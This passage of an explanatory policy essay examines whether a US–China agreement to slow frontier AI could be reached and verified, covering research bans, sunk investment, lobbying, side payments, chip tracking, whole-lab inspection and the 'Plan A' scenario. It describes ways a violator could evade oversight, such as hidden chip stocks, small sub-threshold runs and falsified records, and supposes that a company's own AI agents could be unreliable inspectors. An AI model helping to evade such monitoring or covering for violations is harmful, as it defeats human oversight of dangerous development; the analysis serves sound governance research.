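Knowledge can also be lost. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could, in a sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. Weapons designers depend on judgement that they build up through practice and pass on in person, and that is hard to write down. If design work stopped for long enough, those designers would retire, and a later generation would have to rediscover much of what they knew.

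Some AI expertise comes from trial and error. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with one older training method when they processed more than 128 examples at a time, and they say the field took years to learn how best to scale transformers. Even a widely used published rule for balancing model size against data turned out to be wrong. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. If a treaty halted that research for long enough that they moved into other work, a country that later broke the treaty would probably lose time to mistakes that today's teams know how to avoid.

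The comparison fails where the knowledge is code. Someone with a bomb designer's notes must still work out how to build the bomb, but a saved training program contains many of its designers' decisions as instructions a computer can run. Old code may need repairs to run on new chips, and somebody still has to keep a huge cluster working, but this is much less to relearn. Using a finished model takes almost no knowledge of how to train one. AI models can also write and explain training code, so part of the expertise survives in the models. Forgetting would therefore make it harder to train a new frontier model after a long halt, but would do little to prevent the use of existing ones. It also can't begin until the halt does, and every year of racing trains more people.

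### Restricting the research itself

A compute cap doesn't stop algorithms from improving, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on them. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady threefold gain. The transformer alone cut compute needs about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress, and the next such jump might come with little warning. Researchers might even find an approach that needs few AI chips, which would make chip monitoring useless.

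Their draft has two main controls. The first would restrict training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list, with inspectors checking the code before training starts. The second would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, with exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars. MIRI says the ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing such work, and would apply to citizens who moved abroad. To enforce it, governments would interview researchers, place auditors in selected organisations and protect whistleblowers. They would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, to make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

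Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea. A government could misuse a system for tracking researchers to target people it dislikes. They answer that an unrestrained race would concentrate far more power, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is close and controllable.

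Enforcement is the weaker part of the plan. A large data centre uses enough electricity to attract notice, while a researcher testing an idea on a few chips looks much like any other programmer. Inspectors might notice an unapproved technique in a large run, but a careful violator would stay below 10²² FLOP. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small experiments often fail to reveal which ideas will matter at scale. Secret research on a few chips would therefore be slow, though it might still produce a breakthrough.

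The controls also assume that people do the research. Governments can interview tens of thousands of specialists, but interviews would miss much of the work if AI systems were doing it. Tadepalli notes that AI companies already report faster research from using AI. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, because their draft focuses on training and after that point governments would have to police the use of models too.

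## Do sunk investment and the groups that profit from racing lock rivals in?

Even if inspectors could enforce a limit on AI, leaders would still have to agree to it, and each year of racing adds to the money and jobs that a limit would threaten. Barnett thinks governments could reverse AI companies' political influence but would struggle to undo society's dependence on AI.

### How much money is at stake

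Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their expected spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

The companies borrow a growing share of this money. In November the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers, the large technology firms that run the biggest data centres, would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bond sales by companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of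 England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. Such ties make trouble at one firm more likely to spread to others.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each and closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026)).

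Investors show little sign of imposing a slowdown. Hutcheson (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute.

### Why past spending matters less than it seems

Money already spent on AI gives governments no reason to prefer racing, because it is gone whether or not they agree to a limit. Economists call this a sunk cost. A country that has spent $100 billion on data centres cannot get that money back by refusing a treaty.

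People don't always reason this way. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, randomly gave discounts to some people buying season tickets at a university theatre. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although everyone held the same ticket. A leader who has publicly staked a country's future on AI may be just as reluctant to write off the investment. But that reluctance is a mistake that advisers or a new government can correct.

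A finished data centre gives its owner a sound reason to keep going, because the owner has already paid most of the cost of using it. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, while chips, other hardware and staff made up nearly all the rest.

In Gan's payoffs for the two-country pause, developing AI costs each country 0.8. Suppose 0.5 of that goes on building data centres and 0.3 on running them. Once the data centres are built, the 0.5 is sunk, and developing AI costs only another 0.3.

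| | Before building | After building |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Advance while the other pauses | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pause while the other advances | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gain from cheating on a pause | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Gain from a mutual pause over a race | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Both countries would still be better off with a mutual pause, but each now gains more by cheating and loses less if the talks fail. The agreement therefore needs better monitoring or heavier penalties than it would have needed earlier.

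This effect fades if the building stops. Large technology companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, and a country training frontier models on old chips is at a disadvantage against a rival with new ones. To stay competitive, it has to keep buying chips, and the cost of chips it hasn't bought yet isn't sunk.

### Debt and share prices create real losers

People who have lent money to AI companies or bought their shares expecting rapid growth would also lose money under a limit, so they have good reason to lobby against it.

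Anthropic's contracts show how spending commitments can lock a company in. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. It owes much of this even if its customers use little, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations.

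*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, $750 billion is eleven years of revenue, and the first-day share price valued the company at about 26 years of revenue. Shareholders have therefore paid mostly for growth that hasn't happened yet. But by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion before the flotation, enough to pay for more than three years of compute at its recent rate of spending.

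The Bank of England warned that the financing could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, and a strict treaty would very likely make them do so. But investors also change their minds without treaties. In one week in November, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value, and prices then partly recovered.

A short delay doesn't seem to frighten shareholders. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after going public, and on 4 December its shares were about 45% above their offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). This is weak evidence of how shareholders would respond to a binding cap lasting years.

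### A limit that leaves customers alone

How much a limit would cost these companies depends on what it restricts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% of the compute serves customers.

Anthropic's accounts let us estimate how such a cap would affect a real company. Its compute bill in the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and revenue at $16.28 billion. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which is more than Downing's entire bill, so the two must be counting different things.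 For simplicity, suppose that all compute spending not used to serve customers went on research that the cap would cover.

| First half of 2026 | Actual | 20% cap, spare chips idle | 20% cap, spare chips serve customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $6.5bn | $1.8bn | $1.8bn |
| Customers | $2.4bn | $2.4bn | $7.1bn |
| Idle | 0 | $4.7bn | 0 |
| Revenue | $16.3bn | $16.3bn | $16.3bn or more |

The cap cuts research by almost three-quarters. The company keeps all its existing revenue even if it leaves every spare chip idle, and it earns more than before if it can find buyers for the extra capacity. Also banning use of the models would have cost it the whole $16.3 billion.

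These figures hold only if customers stay, which depends on whether competitors face the same cap. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to rivals having better models for practical work. A company that limited only its own research would soon have that problem all the time. If the cap applied to everyone, no competitor would pull ahead by being exempt, and businesses that have barely started using today's models could still buy more of them. The share price would be the hardest thing to protect, because investors are paying for future models that the cap would delay.

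The slowdown would also be smaller than the cut in compute suggests. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If research's share of compute falls from 66% to 20% and labour stays the same, progress continues at (20/66)^0.45, or 58%, of its former speed. If AI does nearly all the labour and runs on the same restricted chips, progress slows to about 30% of its former speed.

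A cap on research's share of compute also weakens as total compute grows. Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If Anthropic's compute grew as fast as its spending, 20% of its compute after about ten months would equal 66% of what it had at the start. To hold research down for longer, governments would have to keep lowering the share or set a fixed amount. Either would take away more of the growth investors are counting on.

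Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it expects the division to change if the labs coordinate on pacing.

### How a few losers can block a treaty

Reducing the risk of catastrophe would benefit almost everyone, but each person's share is hard to see, so few people would spend much time campaigning for it. A company that stands to lose billions will hire lobbyists. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain or lose.

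American treaty rules give such groups an advantage. Two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. A president can avoid a Senate vote by signing a political agreement, as Trump did for the incident channel with China, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes leaders as negotiating with a foreign government and with groups at home at the same time. Any deal has to satisfy both. Putnam calls the deals that a country's domestic groups would accept its "win-set". An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

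Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a cap on the share of compute used for research. American groups would approve any cap between 25% and 40%, and Chinese groups any cap between 15% and 30%, so the negotiators can settle anywhere from 25% to 30%. If American companies then persuade enough senators to reject anything below 35%, no deal is possible, even though China's position hasn't changed and most Americans may still want one.

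Putnam also found that divisions at home can help governments reach agreement. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Each government contained a faction that already wanted the policy other countries were demanding, and the foreign demand helped that faction win. By the same logic, people who favour AI safety in Washington and Beijing could strengthen each other without meeting.

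Different limits would also create different opponents:

| Limit | Who would lose most | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | Labs and shareholders counting on much stronger models | Sales of existing models |
| Cap on chip production | Chip makers and their suppliers | Existing data centres, which could become more valuable |
| Ban on releasing model weights | Open-model developers and firms that build on their work | Sales of closed models |
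| Halt to training and use | Nearly the whole industry and its customers | Very little |

The industry would be less likely to block a cap on research compute than a halt, and a cap would divide the companies that sell AI services from those betting on a sudden leap in AI capability.

### Who wants restraint in the United States?

The White House has opposed a slowdown partly on the grounds that China would not join. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A Chinese offer would test whether this is the real reason. The think tank also reports that the administration, despite its dislike of regulation, had quietly built a licensing system for frontier models over the preceding months. The administration seems more willing to control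 American companies than its public statements suggest.

Industry has successfully resisted some restrictions. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open model Kimi K3 in July, the administration considered acting against Chinese open models. American technology companies objected strongly, and by September the administration had not acted against Chinese open models and had exempted them from its licensing system. The companies were defending their access to a rival country's models, so a company's nationality does not reliably predict whether it will oppose a limit.

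AI companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Fifteen months later, Brockman and Altman proposed joint limits on the labs. The two positions are compatible if Brockman opposes a patchwork of state laws but would accept a limit that binds every lab. It is still unclear which limits OpenAI would support if a government proposed them.

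Others in the industry have asked for restraint, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' July statement on pacing. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic's prospectus commits the company to outside evaluators but treats most other pacing measures as steps the whole industry must take together. The company's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company in this position has the same incentives as a country in the prisoner's dilemma, so it can sincerely want a common limit and still race as hard as it can without one.

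Shareholders can't easily stop Anthropic from accepting a limit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. The company must also weigh its public mission against profit. Lenders and suppliers have more leverage, because the company has to pay them however the founders vote.

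The elections of November 2026 weakened the industry's opposition to regulation. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and the electricity bills they blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that industry campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, and that strong AI legislation was much more likely as a result.

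The election result is weaker evidence of support for a treaty. Transformer found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local contests and ballot measures, and voters who worry about electricity bills don't necessarily want a deal with China. New laws would still need Trump's signature, and only the president can negotiate with Beijing. But the elections show that a rich industry can spend heavily and lose, which is evidence against the idea that its political influence is permanent.

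### Who wants restraint in China?

China's government treats AI as an industry to promote. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. Officials whose careers depend on such targets have reason to resist limits on AI. So do companies like Alibaba, which in February 2025 promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years and later said it would spend more. Open models are also central to China's efforts to win influence abroad, according to the Center for American Progress, so a ban on releasing them would hurt Beijing more than Washington.

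Chinese companies have less power to block their government, though. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $34 billion of shares two days before trading was due to begin. The following summer, the government barred tutoring companies from making a profit on school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. Beijing can impose huge losses on investors when its leaders want to. But in both cases they were pursuing domestic aims, so we can't infer from either case whether they would do the same to keep a bargain with the United States.

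Some influential Chinese scientists favour strict limits. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts signed a statement with Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. They said no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Yao is among China's most honoured scientists, but the signatories could not commit the government to anything.

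The Communist Party has its own reason to worry about AI, because a system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably fear a mistake by an American lab more than one by a Chinese company they believe they control. If so, they would welcome limits on American labs but see less need for limits on their own. A September post by the state broadcaster CCTV fits this reading. In it, CCTV wanted talks to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and demanded that the United States first prove its rules bind its own companies.

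Some experts took one of Xi's calls for human control of AI as a hint that China might restrict its open models if they became dangerous. There is much less evidence about China than about the United States because Chinese ministries and companies rarely argue in public, and an outsider could easily mistake their silence for agreement.

### How presidents have paid opponents to accept limits

When powerful groups oppose a treaty, leaders can offer them something in return for their support, which Putnam calls a side payment. American presidents have used side payments to win over the military and the Senate.

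In 1963 John F. Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, to support a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The chiefs saw military disadvantages in it and asked for four safeguards:

- an extensive programme of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists
- the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly if necessary
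- better means of detecting Soviet violations and following foreign nuclear programmes.

Kennedy accepted the safeguards, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,050 nuclear tests after the treaty, nearly all of them underground. The safeguards helped win a ban that greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but they also protected the weapons development that many supporters of a test ban had hoped to stop.

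Barack Obama made a different kind of payment in 2010 to win Republican votes for New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Republican senators, led by Jon Kyl, wanted money to modernise the weapons that remained. The administration pledged about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, and more than $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour, though Kyl voted against it.

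Obama's payment left the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads intact, since newer warheads still counted towards it. The payment made the remaining arsenal more modern and more expensive, although the government would have had to replace many of those ageing weapons even without a treaty. In 2012, when Congress was cutting spending, it provided less than the plan called for, and some Republicans accused Obama of breaking the bargain. Opponents who expect a similar shortfall will ask for payment before they agree to a deal.

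### What would the payment be for AI?

An American president could offer the armed forces a version of the 1963 safeguards. The government might fund safety research and whatever work on smaller models the agreement allows, keep a team of experts in national laboratories, stay able to restart large training runs, and spend more on monitoring China. Better monitoring would strengthen the agreement. The ability to restart quickly would reassure the military, but China would have to worry that the United States could abandon the agreement just as quickly.

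Research that an agreement still permits could do the most damage, much as underground testing did, because better algorithms would weaken a cap on training runs. A president could limit this damage by funding work on defence and safety and leaving research on more capable models out of the bargain.

A closer parallel to the 2010 payment would be spending on AI that already exists. The government could buy current models for the armed forces, strengthen the computer systems of hospitals and power companies, or promise AI firms long contracts. This would replace some of the sales that companies expected from stronger models without loosening the cap. But it would also make more customers dependent on the industry, and China might see the military purchases themselves as a threat.

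Chinese opponents would want something too, and easier access to American chips is an obvious candidate. That would please Chinese AI companies and American chip makers, who would otherwise have reasons to oppose a deal. But if the agreement later collapsed, China would have more computing power for the race that followed. The United States could reduce this risk by allowing the chips only in data centres that inspectors can visit.

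The most direct payment would compensate labs for chips they can no longer use for research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If it split that money between research and other uses as it did in the first half of the year, a 20% research cap would free about $5.3 billion of compute a quarter, or $21 billion a year. Compensating Anthropic in full would cost more than twice as much a year as the New START pledge for laboratories and factories, without adjusting for inflation, and would cover only one company. The bill would be lower if Anthropic could sell the spare capacity to customers.

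An early promise of compensation might lead companies to build more data centres so they could claim for them. Governments could avoid this by paying only for chips that a company owned or had ordered before a fixed date. Waiting would still be expensive. If Anthropic's compute spending quadruples again, the same compensation would cost about $85 billion a year by late 2027, as much as Obama pledged to the nuclear laboratories and factories over a decade.

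## Does checking an agreement get harder the longer the race runs?

Inspectors checking an AI agreement have to find the chips and then see what people are doing with them. Finding chips gets harder as companies build and resell more of them. Seeing how people use them may get easier, because researchers are still developing the tools for this.

### What inspectors would look at

The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because nobody can develop frontier AI without it (United Nations, 2025). The most advanced chips are also hard to make in secret, because a single Dutch company makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could start with the chip factories' production records, follow the sales records to each buyer and count the chips on the buyer's premises. A chip would be unaccounted for if inspectors couldn't find it and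 no owner could prove it had been scrapped.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes such a gap. A Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Inspectors could start by tracing the other 50,000, though the difference doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them to China.

Satellite images and electricity records help to find undeclared sites, but this gets harder as newer chips do more work per watt. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 500,000 H100s need more than 600 megawatts before cooling, about as much as a large power station produces. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* estimates that the growth of data centres by 2030 will require 40–90 gigawatts for computing power equal to that of 80–160 million H100s. At that efficiency, about half a kilowatt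 per H100-equivalent, the equivalent of 500,000 H100s would need only 250 to 280 megawatts, and its owner could spread it over many sites. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

Inspectors who know where the chips are can install cameras to check that nobody removes them. They can also slow the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip that answers customers' questions sends out little more than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still serve customers but would be little use in a large training run.

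In another method, the operator logs every job its chips perform, and inspectors re-run a random sample on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Sampling works well against anything large. If inspectors re-run 1% of jobs and a forbidden training run is spread over 1,000 jobs, the chance of missing all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The operator could leave jobs out of the log, so inspectors also need to check that the recorded jobs account for nearly all the time the chips were available. Building computers that both governments trust is the hard part, because each will suspect the other of tampering.

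Other promises are harder to check than a limit on training. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The pledge about human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit, would probably face these obstacles.

### Could inspectors simply sit inside the labs?

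Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments don't need to wait for better tools. Under their proposal for "whole-lab inspection", published in August, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read (but not change) internal messages, code, work logs and records of compute use. The companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes, so they could grant access quickly.

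Inspectors with this much access could enforce limits that can't be checked by counting chips. To stop AI systems from doing AI research on their own, inspectors could look at the jobs using the most compute and ask what each was for. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision and forbid the agents to start training runs. They could examine the data used in post-training, when developers teach an already trained model particular skills, and allow work on medicine but not on hacking. The cap Dean and Larsen propose on the share of compute used for research would also need this kind of access, because the same chip can switch between research and serving customers.

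One objection is that inspectors would learn the labs' secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets already leak through staff moves, publications and espionage. That is a fair description of current security, but an inspector could legally read the whole code repository, whereas a spy usually gets fragments. The country that is ahead also has more to lose, so the exchange would currently favour China, whose models are several months behind. A longer race could weaken this objection if the two countries drew level, or strengthen it if one pulled further ahead.

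Inspectors inside known labs also wouldn't see a secret government project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja would look for one by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the compute that labs declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use. Their plan therefore still depends on a good count of the world's chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* found that most verification methods needed years of research before they would be ready. It also found that physical access can often replace missing technology, which supports Choussat and Khoja. But whole-lab inspection relies on records from the inspected company's own systems. A company with its government's help could falsify some of these records, and inspectors would have to catch this through interviews, whistleblowers and their own hardware counts.

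Inspection gets harder as AI does more of the research, because inspectors can't read everything that thousands of AI agents write in a day. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors search the records for violations using the company's own AI agents or outside agents that the inspectors trust. The company's own agents would be unreliable if the company were hiding violations. Whole-lab inspection would probably work best if it began while people still directed most of the work.

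Choussat and Khoja think it could support a slowdown for many years, which would give governments time to develop less intrusive methods. Their case is strongest for publicly known labs, where a lack of technology is a poor excuse for refusing to negotiate.

### The starting-inventory problem

The later an agreement starts, the more previously sold chips inspectors must account for. Some of those chips will have changed hands several times, some will be scrap, and smugglers will have sold others without keeping records. New chips are fairly simple to track, because inspectors can record each one as it leaves the factory.

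Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, most countries must declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check these declarations by measuring what is there. Showing that a declaration is complete is much harder. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's chemical tests suggested that the country had done so several times. North Korea then refused to let inspectors examine two sites that might have settled the matter. Plutonium production leaves chemical traces, but an empty data centre contains no comparable evidence of how many chips it once held.

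Gaps also appear when nobody is cheating. In *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996), the US Department of Energy reported that the United States had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium, and that its records and measurements differed by 2.8 tonnes. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so the difference was enough for about 350 bombs. The department attributed it mainly to inaccurate measurements, material stuck in equipment and poor estimates of what had gone into waste. The United States had guarded this material closely for decades and still couldn't account for about 2.5% of it. Chips should be easier to track because they are whole objects with serial numbers, but private companies have sold them around the world with far less security than plutonium.

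Smuggling has already left gaps in chip sales records. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so Beijing could order their owners to declare them. But Washington would struggle to check the declarations, because the sales records for smuggled chips are false or missing.

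The table shows what happens if inspectors miss 1% of the world's chips, first with a stock about the size of 2025's and then with one ten times larger.

| | Stock of 20 million | Stock of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents unaccounted for | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Time they need to perform 10²⁸ operations | 19 months | 8 weeks |
| Monitored chips for each hidden one | 99 | 99 |
| Share that inspectors must find to leave only 200,000 hidden | 99% | 99.9% |

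The times assume that the chips run at full speed, which they wouldn't in practice, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

If anyone who performs 10²⁸ operations can train a catastrophically dangerous model, the absolute number of hidden chips matters, as Barnett argues. With the larger stock, a cheat could finish training in two months, perhaps before anyone noticed, and inspectors would have to be ten times more thorough to restore the original level of safety. If each government worries only about falling behind the other, the hidden share of the world's chips matters instead. A cheat with 1% of the chips is outnumbered 99 to 1 whether the stock is large or small, so waiting has not made the agreement harder to check.

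The risk from a small hidden project depends partly on the type of agreement. Under a complete halt, the monitored labs stand still, so a hidden project can eventually overtake them however few chips it has. If the monitored labs are allowed to keep improving their models slowly, a small hidden project will find it hard to catch up. But even a model well behind the best could help someone build a weapon, so a small share of hidden chips isn't always safe. Better algorithms also make each hidden chip more useful over time.

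Chips hidden before an agreement starts wear out and become outdated. If inspectors control all new production, a cheat can't replace them, and they make up a shrinking share of a growing world stock. They are therefore most dangerous in the first years of the agreement, when inspectors also have the least experience.

### Plan A: a deal in 2029

In July 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project described how an agreement could work even if it started late. In their scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters recommend this course, which they call "Plan A", but stress that they aren't predicting it. Their estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3% to 15%.

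*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year the count covers every company that owns more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. In the meantime, all new training stops, though people can keep using existing models, and each country installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that no training is happening. Inspectors can't trace about 1% of chip sales. They find half of the missing chips in data centres visible on satellite images, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

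Commentators often repeat that inspectors could track 98.5% of existing chips. That figure comes from Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario and the forecasters' supporting model contain several other figures that measure different things. The table converts them all to chips, using the forecasters' estimate that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

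| What the figure measures | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that inspectors can't track, according to Alexander | 1.5% | 3 million |
| The most that each side thinks the other could be hiding after a year | about 1% | 2 million |
| Sales still untraced after the satellite search | 0.5% | 1 million |
| The covert Chinese project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
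| What China could divert without clear evidence reaching the United States (80% range) | 0.1–1.4% | 200,000–2.8 million |

The stock of 200 million is also a forecast. It is about nine times the stock at the end of 2025, above the top of the range that Majkut and colleagues give for data-centre growth by 2030. With a smaller stock, the same percentages would mean fewer hidden chips.

The forecasters expect about half of the 200 million to be doing AI research, with 200 times the covert project's compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. They want to use that time to make AI safe, and they expect better inspection tools to expose a project of this size long before it succeeds.

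Alexander describes a separate deadline that would apply even if nobody had hidden a chip. Once people can train a dangerous model on the sort of hardware a university owns, the compute becomes practically untrackable. He suggests this is a few decades away. Ordinary devices are still far from replacing data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest training run spread over scattered sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. The same article reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on linked phones and personal computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world.

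Both periods could be shorter. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by 2025, more than the 500,000 in the scenario's entire covert project. Many of those chips are probably in data centres that inspectors would find, and all of them will be old by 2029, but 500,000 still looks like a modest assumption. A project with 2.8 million H100-equivalents would have 5.6 times the compute. By Tadepalli's formula for software progress, it would advance about twice as fast with the same researchers, and 5.6 times as fast if AI running on its chips did all the research.

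The "few decades" also depend on algorithms improving much more slowly than they do now. At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the wait could be only about six years. Plan A is meant to slow this progress by encouraging labs to improve their models with more compute instead of better algorithms. But it also makes nearly all AI research public so that rivals can check each other's work, which means a hidden project could use anything the labs published.

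The cost of monitoring is unlikely to stop the plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that companies could declare. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the interview, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

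Politics is a bigger threat to the agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. He also points out that the forecasters themselves see a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or is badly damaged within ten years. By their estimates, a covert project could not succeed that soon.

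Plan A is still a serious answer to the claim that 2029 would be too late to count the chips. But it relies on the deal starting about a year before AI can take over the coding in AI research. A hidden project that already had such an AI when the deal began would need far fewer people and could move much faster. If AI progresses faster than the scenario assumes, a deal signed in 2029 would miss that deadline, even if inspectors could find just as many chips.

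### Better tools can arrive during a race

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority with its own inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it didn't want foreign inspectors on its territory, and nobody had another way to see what was happening there. In 1955 it also turned down President Eisenhower's offer to let each country photograph the other from the air.

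Satellites let each side check the other's weapons without permission. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite, and within a few years both it and the Soviet Union could count missile silos from space. Their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences relied on this. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide the weapons covered by the agreements from them. Verification had become much easier after 26 years of racing, even though there was far more to verify.

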